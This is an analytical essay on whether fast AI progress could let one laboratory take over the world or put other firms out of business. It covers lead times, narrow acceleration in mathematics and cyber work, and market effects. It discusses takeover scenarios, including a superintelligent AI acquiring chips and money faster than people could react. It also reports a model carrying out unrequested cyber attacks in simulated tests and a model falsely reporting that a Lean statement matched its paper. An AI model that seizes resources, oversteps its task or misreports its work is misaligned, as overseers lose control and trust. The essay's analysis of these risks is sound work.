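A slow take-off could still leave one organisation far ahead. In 2019, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that it might give someone a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough of a technological lead to take over the world. He reasoned that a 30-year lead would probably have been enough since the Industrial Revolution. If AI makes technology advance 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should have the same effect. Leads of that length are common, so a firm might already have one at the start and only need to keep it for a few years.

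He later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that this last step was mistaken because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a leader has 100 secret ideas and its competitors find ten new ideas a month, the leader is ten months ahead. If everyone finds ideas ten times as fast, the same 100 ideas put it only one month ahead, and it would need 1,000 to stay ten months ahead.

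Kokotajlo illustrates this with two cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate along the slip road, the distance between them grows, but the second car still arrives three seconds after the first. The opening table shows the same pattern, which applies to laboratories that share nothing. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, that research acts like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance between them then grows only slightly, and the gap in time shrinks sharply.

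If the leader always has 1.5 times as many ideas to work with as its rivals, the time they need to catch up with what it knows today depends on how fast public knowledge grows. They need about seven months if public knowledge doubles every year, and about 18 days if it doubles every month. Faster growth therefore leaves the leader much less time to use the same proportional lead.

Both measures matter for a firm that sells AI. Customers compare the products on sale today, so the ratio determines how attractive the leader's product is. Whether a competitor survives depends on how long it must wait before it can offer something similar. Kokotajlo's correction therefore weakens the case for obsolescence most when research is widely shared, and only slightly when the leader produces most of the new ideas and can keep them to itself.

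Kokotajlo still thinks a decisive advantage is possible, and suggests that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start of a take-off lasting several years could probably achieve one. He expects theft, leaks and spying to speed up less than AI research, but does not know whether this would outweigh the automatic shortening of the lead. Driving a competitor out of business is much easier than taking over the world, so it might require a smaller share of the research. It would also take much less time, though probably more than the 18 days in the example.

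### Byrnes and a method that needs little research

The researcher Steven Byrnes expects a sudden local take-off for a different reason. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that large language models will never become superintelligent, and that the breakthrough will come from a new kind of learning algorithm, more like the one in the human brain. He cites the brain as evidence that such an algorithm exists. Its basic design has to fit into a small genome, yet people have used it to invent farming, science and computers, none of which it evolved for.

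He thinks this method would need very little work to go from first doing something impressive to far exceeding human ability. He guesses between zero and 30 person-years of research, taking at most two years and possibly less than a week. Training would need about a thousandth of the computing power that large language models used in 2022, perhaps a single gaming graphics card. The gains would come from people finding a much better method, without the AI having to improve itself, and most would arrive before the AI was good at research.

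This would remove several of the delays described earlier. The developers would not need a large data centre or the revenue to pay for one. Byrnes expects a full training run to take perhaps two weeks, and thinks the developers might not use the system for anything before it became superintelligent. Competitors would then have had no earlier system to copy or product to worry about.

Under Byrnes's assumptions, a firm could easily take the lead, but its rivals could easily catch up. He estimates that once the method was known, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such a system. A competitor with 300 researchers could do 30 person-years of work in about five weeks if they could divide it perfectly. The lead would therefore depend almost entirely on secrecy and on whether the first system could do something decisive before the method got out. Byrnes thinks it could, since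 a superintelligent AI might acquire chips and money much faster than anyone could react.

Byrnes's argument is weakest where it claims there would be no intermediate stage. A crude version of the new method would probably work on a large cluster of chips long before anyone could run it on a gaming card. Researchers might also combine it with a language model, which would produce useful systems earlier and make progress smoother. Go is a partial precedent, since computers took many years to pass through the range of human ability, though the last stretch was quick. Byrnes doubts that combining the methods would help, because language models get most of their ability from imitating human text and the new method would not. He also challenges his critics to name what would slow the system's progress just below superintelligence. One candidate is the algorithm's efficiency, which might need years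 of small improvements even after someone had found the right general idea.

The 2026 records from Anthropic and OpenAI are not a direct test of this view, because both describe progress with language models. Byrnes guessed in 2025 that human-level AI of this kind was probably 5 to 25 years away. If he is right, the current distance between laboratories is almost no help in predicting who will win, because the new method might come from a group that is not in the race.

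### Why past lags may mislead

METR puts Anthropic's progress at 1.9 times its old pace and that of all developers together at 1.4 times, which allows a rough check on whether Anthropic is now pulling ahead. If both had started at the same level and rate, Anthropic would gain about six months of old-pace progress on the others each year, and the others would need a little over four months at their new pace to cover it. That lead would be useful, but it would take a year to build, and some of it may reflect an earlier period in which Anthropic's scores were too low.

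A longer record of lags would help to decide between Hanson's prediction of shared progress and Yudkowsky's prediction of a local explosion. An index such as the ECI can show how long a model stays at the top before another firm overtakes it, and how long an open model, which anyone can download and run, takes to match its score. If these times stayed short while capability grew rapidly, that would favour Hanson. If models stayed at the top for long periods, that would suggest that secrecy and chips were keeping the leading firms ahead.

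But a constant lag in time can hide a growing gap in capability. Suppose open models always match the best closed model after six months. If the best closed model improves by 15 ECI points a year, open models are 7.5 points behind, and if that pace doubles, they are 15 points behind. A benchmark that both models have nearly mastered can also hide the gap, since neither can score above 100 per cent.

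Release dates also leave out the time a firm uses a model privately before releasing it. If a firm uses a model for four months before selling it, and a competitor matches it six months after the release, the real lag is ten months. A firm can therefore double its lead by holding its models back for longer, without any change in the public record. Open developers would also have fewer outputs to learn from, so lags measured while the best models were on sale may underestimate the lags when firms withhold them.

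Most importantly, earlier lags come from a time when people did nearly all the research. Suppose one laboratory is three months ahead when AI starts to make its research four times as fast. Over the next three months, it makes as much progress as would previously have taken a year, while its rival makes three months' worth and only then gets the same speed-up. The gap has grown from three months of progress at the old pace to twelve. The rival now also works four times as fast and needs three months to cover that distance, so the lead in time is still three months. But during those three months, the rival's best model is as far behind the leader's as a year-old model would have been before, and its customers would see that gap if the leader released everything immediately.

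## Rapid gains limited to one field of work

A laboratory with a long lead threatens only the firms whose work its model can do. How many firms that includes depends on whether gains in one field carry over to others. Several times, AI has improved very quickly at one kind of work while changing little elsewhere.

### Why one field can improve first

Rapid gains are most likely in a field where a computer can check answers with little computation and generate its own practice material, without waiting for physical experiments.

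Quick checking matters because of how laboratories train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, something scores each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. If a model solves a certain kind of problem in 1 per cent of attempts, it has a 99 per cent chance of at least one success to learn from in 500 attempts. A program that checks each attempt in a second would finish in about eight minutes, while an expert who needs an hour for each would take 500 hours.

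The checker also has to be accurate. About five of those 500 attempts are right. If the checker wrongly accepts 1 per cent of the rest, it also lets through about five wrong ones, so about half of the attempts the model learns from are wrong.

| Field | How to check an answer | Source of practice | Wait for a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | The rules show who won | Games against itself | Seconds |
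| Formal mathematics | A program checks every step | New statements to prove | Seconds to hours |
| Cyber security | A test network shows whether an intrusion worked | Simulated networks | Minutes to hours |
| Protein structure | Comparison with a laboratory measurement | Decades of published measurements | Months, for a new measurement |
| Medicine | A clinical trial | A limited number of past trials | Years |
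| Running a company | Profit, which also depends on much else | Few records of how managers decided | Years |

### Faster research without broader ability

AI research falls partly in the easy group, since a program can time a piece of code but cannot easily measure whether a research direction is worth a year's work. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms improve both narrow capability at AI research (C₁) and broad capability at economically valuable work (C₂). Only C₁ feeds back into research, so the condition for self-sustaining acceleration does not include C₂.

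Whether broad capability accelerates too depends on the pass-through, the percentage gain in C₂ from a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency. The growth rate of C₂ is the pass-through multiplied by the growth rate of efficiency. In the earlier laboratory, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the rate of improvement rises by about 7 per cent with each doubling of efficiency. If the pass-through falls by 10 per cent with each doubling, the growth rate of broad capability falls by about 3.5 per cent each time. After ten doublings, the laboratory's algorithms are improving twice as fast as at the start, but broad capability is growing 30 per cent more slowly.

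The pass-through could fall because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation tasks, while there may not be enough data to train AI for other kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues call their clean division a strong simplification. They think a narrow acceleration would plausibly include much of mathematics and programming, where answers are also easy to check. The acceleration would affect the economy very unevenly, and the gains might eventually spread to work that is harder to check.

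Ord argues that many of the standard equations for an intelligence explosion describe only an "efficiency explosion", which gives a laboratory more AI researchers without making any of them more intelligent. He treats the result as a lower bound, because the laboratory could also have those researchers work on a more intelligent system.

### Growth spurts and the slow component

A growth spurt, as described earlier, ends when a process that AI cannot improve holds back one that it can. If the computing costs of the two processes add up, overall efficiency A follows from the efficiency of each:

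1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Here A₁ is for the process that AI cannot improve, and A₂ is for the one it can. In the table, the second process starts with 80 per cent of the computing cost, so the starting values are A₁ = 5, A₂ = 1.25 and A = 1.

| A₂ | Improvement in A₂ since the start | Overall efficiency A | Gain in A from a further 1% gain in A₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | none | 1 | 0.80% |
| 5 | 4 times | 2.5 | 0.50% |
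| 20 | 16 times | 4 | 0.20% |
| 80 | 64 times | 4.7 | 0.06% |
| 320 | 256 times | 4.9 | 0.02% |
| no limit | no limit | 5 | 0% |

The first fourfold improvement in A₂ makes the whole system 2.5 times as efficient. The fourth adds less than 5 per cent, and further work on A₂ could never raise A above 5. Someone who saw only the first two rows could easily mistake the spurt for the start of an explosion. Progress would resume if AI began to improve the other process too.

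Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains in work that is easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster. They expect less help with the model's basic design, which is harder to check. The code-speed tests at Anthropic and the small training runs at OpenAI both measure easily checked work, so they are weak evidence about the harder-to-check work that may end up limiting progress.

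### AlphaZero and the chess world

The chess program AlphaZero is probably the purest example of a take-off confined to one field. DeepMind gave it the rules and let it play against itself. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported that it overtook Stockfish, a leading chess engine, after four hours of training. It then won 28 games of a 100-game match against Stockfish and drew the other 72. In those four hours, AlphaZero played a huge number of games using thousands of specialised chips. It also mastered Go and the Japanese game shogi by the same method, but needed a separate training run for each game.

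Rivals caught up within a few years. Volunteers used the same method to build an open-source engine, Leela Chess Zero, which beat Stockfish in the final of a major computer championship in 2019. Stockfish's developers added a neural network to their engine in 2020. DeepMind did not sell AlphaZero, so no chess software company had to compete with it for customers.

Most professional players kept their jobs. Computers had been able to beat the world chess champion since 1997, but spectators still paid to watch people play each other. Players studied AlphaZero's games and borrowed some of its ideas. But the Go champion Lee Sedol, who had lost to DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo in 2016, retired in 2019 and gave AI's superiority as a reason.

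### AlphaFold and the biologists

AlphaFold, also from DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. In a 2020 competition that compared predictions with unpublished laboratory measurements, its second version reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100. The organisers regarded about 90 as comparable to a laboratory result. Its developers trained it on roughly 170,000 structures that biologists had spent about half a century measuring, because it could not learn by playing against itself.

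DeepMind released the code in July 2021, the same month that a university group led by David Baker published a strong competing system. DeepMind later published predictions for about 200 million proteins. Baker, recognized for his work on protein design, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and John Jumper. Biologists still add more than 10,000 measured structures a year to the main public archive, and many now start from a prediction when interpreting their measurements.

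Drug companies mostly became users of AlphaFold. A better prediction speeds up only one step in making a drug, and clinical trials take as long as before. If a company spends 12 years on a drug, including six months on finding a protein's structure, an instant prediction shortens the project by about 4 per cent.

DeepMind later shared less of its work. It published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 without the code, and within about four months the start-up Chai Discovery released a model with comparable performance. Neither chess nor protein science offers an example of firms failing within weeks, but both are weak tests of whether that could happen, because DeepMind gave away much of the benefit and did not try to take over either market.

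### Mathematics from 2025 to 2026

AI's recent gains in mathematics were less sudden than AlphaZero's but cover a much larger field. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5 per cent when the tier launched in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent 14 months later, in September 2026.

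The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected set in June 2026, with 43 Tier 4 problems instead of 50. But the errors cannot explain much of the rise. If 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to score correctly, a perfect model would still have reached 58 per cent.

Claims about unsolved problems changed just as quickly. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had only found published solutions that the list's keeper did not know about. By August 2026, OpenAI was publishing ten AI-generated results at once, according to Howlett's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs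 commit research misconduct, experts say*. In September, it published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a million-dollar prize. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the company said its model took 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from one unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results. They include a claimed proof that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers, has no zeros in a certain region. A mathematician quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI Solved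 One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* said that a person who proved this would win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says an average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. If all 4,000 problems took that long, 1,000 copies of the model could attempt them all in 12 hours. However, the zeta result and a few others did not follow the standard procedure. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that people edited the zeta paper for readability.

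OpenAI was probably not the only firm making this progress. According to Hindustan Times, the company says it set its model to work on the million-dollar problems only after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one. If that is true, the surge was limited to one field but involved more than one firm.

### How far anyone has checked the proofs

Mathematics seems ideal for easy checking because a computer can verify every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. But Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that only about 42 per cent of OpenAI's main results had a Lean version. An OpenAI representative said the company had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

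OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. One contained a sign error that invalidated an argument, and the other two relied on the same construction, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company also revised 14 others. Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4 per cent of the release, but that figure covers only problems found quickly. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

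A valid Lean proof can still prove the wrong thing, because Lean does not check that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. *MechAlign* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) examined 201 main results from 173 of OpenAI's Lean projects with the help of an AI reviewer. In one case, the manuscript claimed that a two-dimensional object with certain properties exists, but the formal statement did not require the object to be two-dimensional. OpenAI acknowledged this gap in its notes. GPT-6 Astra had access to the whole project and still reported that the two versions matched. The review is preliminary because it relied mainly on the descriptions in the Lean files and did not verify them against the papers.

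The Navier–Stokes proof has a similar problem. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that its Lean version does not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

People also have to understand a proof before they can build on it. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague of the writer who could not follow OpenAI's paper on one of his favourite problems. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) found that 40 per cent of the OpenAI proofs he measured were longer with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13 per cent in Lean's main library. Such padding gives the reader more to get through, though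 it does not make a proof wrong.

If a specialist needed a week to read each manuscript, one person would take almost 14 years to read all 722, and 100 people would take about seven weeks. Human review has become the slow component of mathematics, much like A₁ in the formula for growth spurts. This delay would matter less if AI reviewers became reliable enough to replace specialists, or if users cared only that a result was true.

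The gap is wider when a proof concerns the physical world. In October, OpenAI said its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. According to Peter Woit's post *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the physicists who reviewed the material mainly checked that its Lean version matched its written claims. Woit objects that a related construction, which OpenAI presented as a completion of the Standard Model of particle physics, has no Higgs field, an essential part of that model. Lean can confirm that a construction has the stated properties, but physicists must still judge whether those properties describe nature.

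### Cyber capability

Cyber security also gives a model clear feedback, since an attempt to enter a test network either works or fails. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that the newest models had exceeded its earlier trend.

In September, the institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed an attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates depend on each model's tendency to attempt such attacks as well as its skill, so they do not mean that Astra is almost five times as capable.

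Almost every firm depends on computer networks, so a model with strong cyber skills, unlike a chess program, can affect firms far outside its own field. Laboratories therefore restrict these skills even when they release the rest of a model. But being able to break into an insurer's network does not make a model able to settle insurance claims, so the insurer could suffer a serious attack without facing a new competitor.

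### The Goodhart singularity

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that an isolated laboratory full of AI researchers would have this problem. Its models would score better and better and seem to be approaching superintelligence, but would perform much worse outside the laboratory.

Reed first claims that AI, like people, needs practice to become good at most things. Leading models have passed law exams while still losing at noughts and crosses. Laboratories now add many skills one at a time by building training environments. He cites Mechanize, a company that makes them, where an engineer spends about a week on an environment that fixes a single weakness. If broad ability required 10,000 such fixes, one engineer would need about 190 years to make them.

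AI researchers could build the environments much faster than people, so Reed thinks the main obstacle is missing data rather than the engineer's week. The internet contains an enormous amount of code, which is the finished work itself, but for most other jobs it contains only descriptions and advice. He compares this to learning chess from commentary without seeing the games. Claude, for example, writes persuasive strategy advice for the board game Dominion but is not very good at playing it.

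Reed doubts that extra practice in simulation would help enough, because AI researchers who have never seen a job done well cannot tell whether their simulated version rewards the right behaviour. He notes that even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the fixes that pass one benchmark's automatic grading. He also argues that some information does not exist until a product reaches the market, because customers reveal what they want only by choosing. On this view, broad superintelligence would require slow and expensive deployment across the economy.

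### Whether better learning methods could spread the gains

Critics of this argument reply that a narrow system only has to discover a method for learning new fields quickly, not master every field itself. Ord gives two early examples of AI improving general tools: a 2016 system that found better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks, and a 2022 system that found more efficient ways to multiply matrices. Improvements like these reduce the computation needed for training in many fields at once, but they do not reduce the amount of data that a field requires.

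Reed answers that even a huge improvement in learning from data achieves nothing if the relevant data does not exist. He has the same doubt about continual learning, in which a model keeps learning while it works. AI researchers would need a varied set of real problems to tell which of two such methods was better, and an isolated laboratory would not have such a set.

This second objection seems too strong. A laboratory could hide several fields from its models during training, then measure how quickly each method learned them. A method that quickly learned an unfamiliar language, an old programming system and a new board game would probably learn some other fields quickly too. But all the hidden fields would come from the laboratory's existing data, so the test would be weaker evidence of how quickly a method could learn work that nobody has recorded.

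AlphaFold's history supports part of each position. AlphaFold relied heavily on attention, a technique researchers had developed for translating text, so a learning method did spread from language to biology. But its developers also needed those 170,000 measured structures.

A laboratory that lacks data can also collect some. Suppose a model needs 100,000 examples to learn to settle insurance claims, and a trial at one insurer produces 50 each working day. Collecting enough examples would take about eight years. With a method that needed a hundredth as much data, it would take 20 working days. Reed's objection is therefore much weaker once a customer agrees to a small trial.

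Delayed results are harder to overcome. If a disputed claim takes six months to resolve, the model cannot learn from the outcome any sooner, however efficiently it learns. Gains could therefore spread within weeks to customer support, where customers soon report that an answer did not help. They would spread much more slowly to medicine or long-term investment, unless the model needed no feedback from those fields.

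### Signs of spread from one field to another

An AI laboratory could get the clearest evidence of whether gains spread between fields by training two identical copies of a model, giving one extra practice in mathematics alone, and testing both on insurance claims. If the copy with extra practice settled 46 per cent of the claims correctly and the other only 40 per cent, some of the benefit would have spread. Researchers would need to repeat this with distant fields, because it is much less surprising when a gain in programming also improves cyber skills.

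Outsiders can compare Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but a simultaneous rise would be weak evidence that models are learning something general. Laboratories train their models on many fields at once, so each score could be rising because of training data for that field. The amount of special preparation each new field required would be better evidence. If a laboratory needed 500 training environments to teach a model tax work, 50 for customs forms and then five for insurance claims, the model would be learning something general. If the number stayed near 500, Reed's account of field-by-field progress would look right.

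Mathematics may soon provide a test of whether a gain in a pure field can reach paying customers. In October, OpenAI claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which proposes a limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain kind of problem. Hindustan Times notes that the hypothesis has implications for fields from computational biology to database management. The result will have reached customers if programmers use it to build much faster software. But a correct disproof could still have no practical use, for example if the faster algorithm saves time only on problems far larger than any business has.

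## How a capability gap puts other firms out of business

A laboratory's better model hurts another company only if customers leave, customers pay less, or investors and lenders stop providing money. Take a company that sells contract-checking software to law firms. A laboratory would put it out of business in roughly these steps:

1. The laboratory, or one of its customers, turns the model into a product that checks contracts.
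2. The new product is better or cheaper than the old one, even after the cost of switching.
3. Law firms switch, or demand a lower price to stay.
4. The company's revenue falls below its costs.
5. Its cash runs low, and nobody will lend to it or invest in it.
6. It closes, or sells what is left to another firm.

The company can interrupt this sequence at several points. It can buy the same model and improve its own product, cut its price, or cut its staff. The steps can also happen out of order, because investors act on what they expect customers to do.

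### Four events on different clocks

People who call a firm obsolete may mean any of four events, and years can pass between the first and the last.

| Event | Cause | Likely timing |
|---|---|---|
| The product is outclassed | Someone starts selling a better one | A single day |
| Investors reprice the firm | They expect lower profits in future | Hours or days after the news |
| The firm stops covering its costs | Enough customers leave or pay less | Months or years |
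| The firm becomes insolvent | It cannot pay what it owes | Usually years, but sooner with large debts |

The third event is closest to obsolescence as defined earlier, but a firm's accounts may show it late. If a rival's price drops below the firm's cost of providing its product, the firm immediately loses money on every new sale, while old contracts still bring in the old price.

A company can become insolvent before many of its customers leave. Even a profitable company with a $200 million loan due next month may fail if no lender will replace the loan. The fastest business failures usually happen this way. In March 2023, depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day, and regulators closed it the next. Software companies have nothing like bank deposits, but one with large debts could still fail if it couldn't refinance them.

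A lower share price makes it more expensive for a company to raise money, though it doesn't reduce revenue. A company worth $1 billion can raise $100 million by giving new investors about 9 per cent of its shares. If its value falls to $420 million, it has to give them about 19 per cent to raise the same sum. Staff paid partly in shares also earn less, and the best of them may leave.

### What happens when nobody renews

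Suppose a software company sells one-year contracts, with starting dates spread evenly over the year. On the day a much better product goes on sale, every customer decides not to renew. After six weeks, 6/52 of the contracts have ended, so the company has lost about 12 per cent of its revenue. It has lost half after six months and all of it after a year.

The table adds made-up finances. The company starts with annual revenue of $100 million, annual costs of $80 million and $40 million in cash. Customers pay monthly. The company finds no new customers and cuts no costs.

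| Share of expiring contracts renewed | Revenue lost after six weeks | Revenue lost after six months | Revenue falls below costs after | Cash runs out after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 50% | 10 weeks | 13.5 months |
| Half | 6% | 25% | 21 weeks | 22 months |
| 90% | 1% | 5% | 25 months | 6 years |

Even if every customer leaves at the first opportunity and the managers do nothing, the company covers its costs for ten weeks and stays open for more than a year. If half the customers renew, it covers its costs for 21 weeks, or for 17 months if it also halves those costs immediately. It could also try to keep every customer by halving its price at renewal, but that would reduce revenue as much as losing half of them, and it would still have to serve them all.

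The company fails sooner if customers pay for the whole year in advance. When they stop renewing, no more cash comes in, but the company still has to provide the service they have paid for. With $40 million in the bank and costs of $80 million a year, it runs out of money in six months.

### Chegg after ChatGPT

Monthly subscriptions protect a firm much less than annual contracts do. Chegg, an American company that sells homework help to students, relied on monthly subscriptions. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, students got a free substitute for much of what Chegg charged for.

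On 1 May 2023, Chegg's chief executive said that ChatGPT was hurting its growth in new customers, and the share price fell by almost half the next day. Revenue fell much more slowly, from $767 million in 2022 to $716 million in 2023 (down 7 per cent) and $618 million in 2024 (down 14 per cent). In the third quarter of 2025, revenue was 43 per cent lower than a year earlier. That October, almost three years after ChatGPT's release, Chegg was still in business but announced that it would cut 45 per cent of its staff.

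Early versions of ChatGPT made many mistakes, which gave students a reason to keep paying for Chegg. At first, Chegg's problem was that fewer new students signed up, and a company that loses only new customers shrinks gradually. A much more capable product might have persuaded existing subscribers to cancel too.

ChatGPT was only one cause of Chegg's decline. In 2024, Google began to show AI-written answers above its search results, and Chegg blamed these for a loss of visitors. Chegg had depended on Google to bring it customers, so it was vulnerable to changes in Google search.

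### The fall in software shares in early 2026

In 2026, shares in many software and data companies fell within days of an AI release. On Friday 30 January, Anthropic released plug-ins for Claude Cowork, its AI agent for office work, that could automate tasks in law, sales, marketing and data analysis. Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026) reports that shares in Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw and the news agency, fell by nearly 18 per cent the following Tuesday. RELX, another provider of legal data, fell 14 per cent, and LegalZoom, which sells legal services online, fell 19.7 per cent. According to *Claude Cowork plugins trigger a SaaS stock selloff*, one index of software companies fell 4 per cent, a loss of more than $285 billion in market value.

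Software shares reached their low more than two months later. *What happened to software stocks after the AI-driven “SaaSpocalypse”?*, from the investment platform Hargreaves Lansdown, calculates that shares in the average software company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 27 per cent between the end of 2025 and 10 April. The index as a whole was down only 7 per cent at its worst. Company results were still broadly fine, but investors had become less certain about what the companies would earn several years later.

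Most of the loss was temporary. By 3 June, a large fund of software shares had risen almost 42 per cent from its April low and was down less than 2 per cent for the year, according to CNA's *Software stocks bounce back* (2026). Hargreaves Lansdown found later in the year that the average company had regained 94 per cent of what it lost. But the typical share price was only 16.7 times expected annual profit, down from 26.6 times in January. Much of the recovery came from higher profit forecasts, so investors were probably still worried about the long run.

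Some companies recovered far better than others. *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي* (Herbert, 2026), a Financial Times article published in Arabic, reports share prices for late November. Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, was still down 58 per cent for the year, and Salesforce and Adobe were each down more than 30 per cent. The security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were up 72 and 89 per cent. Investors had also sold security shares in February, after Anthropic released a tool that finds software flaws, but they later decided that AI-driven attacks would increase demand for protection.

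Share prices can change within four days of a product launch, but they are poor evidence that the product has made other firms obsolete. Those firms' renewal rates would be a better early warning because they measure whether customers stay.

Investors had reason to worry about Salesforce because it charges for each person who uses its software. If a customer pays for 1,000 employees and AI lets it do the same work with 600, Salesforce loses 40 per cent of its revenue from that customer. Bank of America's analysts, quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *US software stocks rebound, seeking to loosen AI's grip*, thought such a shift would permanently damage Salesforce's business model. They considered ServiceNow much safer because large companies rely so heavily on its software in their daily work. CNA reports that investors preferred software companies that charge for usage, which could rise if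 both people and AI agents use the software.

### Selling the model or keeping it

Three weeks after the fall in legal shares, Anthropic had become a supplier to the companies it had seemed about to replace. On 24 February it announced that Claude Cowork would connect to LegalZoom, Salesforce and other companies' products. It also showed how Thomson Reuters had used Anthropic's tools to rebuild its legal assistant. The same day, RELX's legal business, LexisNexis, announced that it was adding Anthropic's legal plug-in to its own AI product. The Law Gazette reports that Thomson Reuters shares gained 11 per cent and RELX shares 5.5 per cent.

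The scenario depends on whether the laboratory with the best model sells it to other firms. Suppose it sells ten insurers a model that could save each of them $50 million a year, and charges each $10 million. Each is $40 million better off, but none has gained on the others. Competition then passes much of the saving on to policyholders. An eleventh insurer that refuses to buy the model has to match the lower prices without the lower costs, so it is the most likely to fail.

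The laboratory's share of the benefit depends on how far behind the next laboratory is. If a rival also charges $10 million for a model that saves each insurer $45 million, an insurer gains $35 million by buying it. The leader, whose model saves each insurer $50 million, can then charge no more than $15 million. With no rival, it could charge almost $50 million. A laboratory that sells its model can take most of the profit while the incumbents stay in business.

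A laboratory that keeps its model to itself has to enter the insurance business. It then gets all of the profit, but only from customers it can win. It can also sell last year's model to insurers while its own insurance company uses this year's. Anthropic's plug-ins were a mild version of this, because Anthropic was already selling models to companies with similar products.

Even free office work might not lower prices by much if it is a small share of a firm's costs. Suppose an insurer spends 70 per cent of its premiums on claims, 15 per cent on commissions to brokers and 15 per cent on office work, and makes no profit. A new insurer that did the office work for a tenth of the cost could charge 13.5 per cent less. Some customers would switch, but many would not, and the old insurers could survive for a while by accepting losses. At a translation agency where translators' pay makes up 80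 per cent of the price, doing the translators' work for a tenth of the cost would cut the price by 72 per cent.

### The assets that a laboratory lacks

*Profiting from technological innovation* (Teece, 1986) explains why customers and imitators often benefit more from an invention than the inventor does. When others can easily copy an invention, much of the profit may go to whoever owns the complementary assets, the other things needed to sell it, such as factories, sales staff and repair services.

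Teece gives the example of EMI, a British music and electronics company that invented the CT scanner, which produces detailed X-ray images of the inside of the body. EMI began selling the scanner in the United States in 1973, but lost the lead within six years and left the business within eight. Later entrants beat it, including General Electric, which already sold and serviced hospital X-ray equipment. According to *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation*, innovators often lose to followers because they have failed to build or get access to assets such as sales and service operations.

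*Capturing Value from Technological Innovation* sets out two other parts of the framework. The first is how well an innovator can prevent copying, which depends on the technology and on legal protection. The second is whether the industry has settled on a dominant design. Until it does, a follower can still win with a better version of the product.

A laboratory that wanted to replace insurers or software companies would need several complementary assets, and AI could speed up only part of the work of getting them.

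| Asset | Work that AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Contacting every potential customer and preparing demonstrations | Waiting for budgets and for old contracts to end |
| Licences | Writing the application | The regulator's review |
| Data | Cleaning and analysing records | Getting access to private records, and waiting for new outcomes |
| Trust | Answering questions and finding errors | Building a record of paying claims and keeping information safe |

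These delays matter most when the lead is short. If a laboratory needs 18 months to get a licence but its lead lasts only six months, existing insurers can buy an equally good model from someone else a year before the laboratory can start selling insurance. With a lead of several years, the laboratory could build the missing assets itself.

The laboratory could also buy a small insurer to get its licence, claims records and experienced staff, though the regulator would normally have to approve the takeover. The insurer's owners could demand a high price if they knew how much the laboratory needed the firm. After the purchase, the laboratory would own one very efficient insurer, which would still have to win customers from all the others.

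### Firms that can copy whole teams

A laboratory with good enough AI might build these assets much faster than any company run by people. Patel, in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), imagines a company whose managers and workers are all AI systems that can do basically anything a person can. The company could make thousands of copies of one excellent engineer, paying only to run them. It could also copy a team that works well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects at once.

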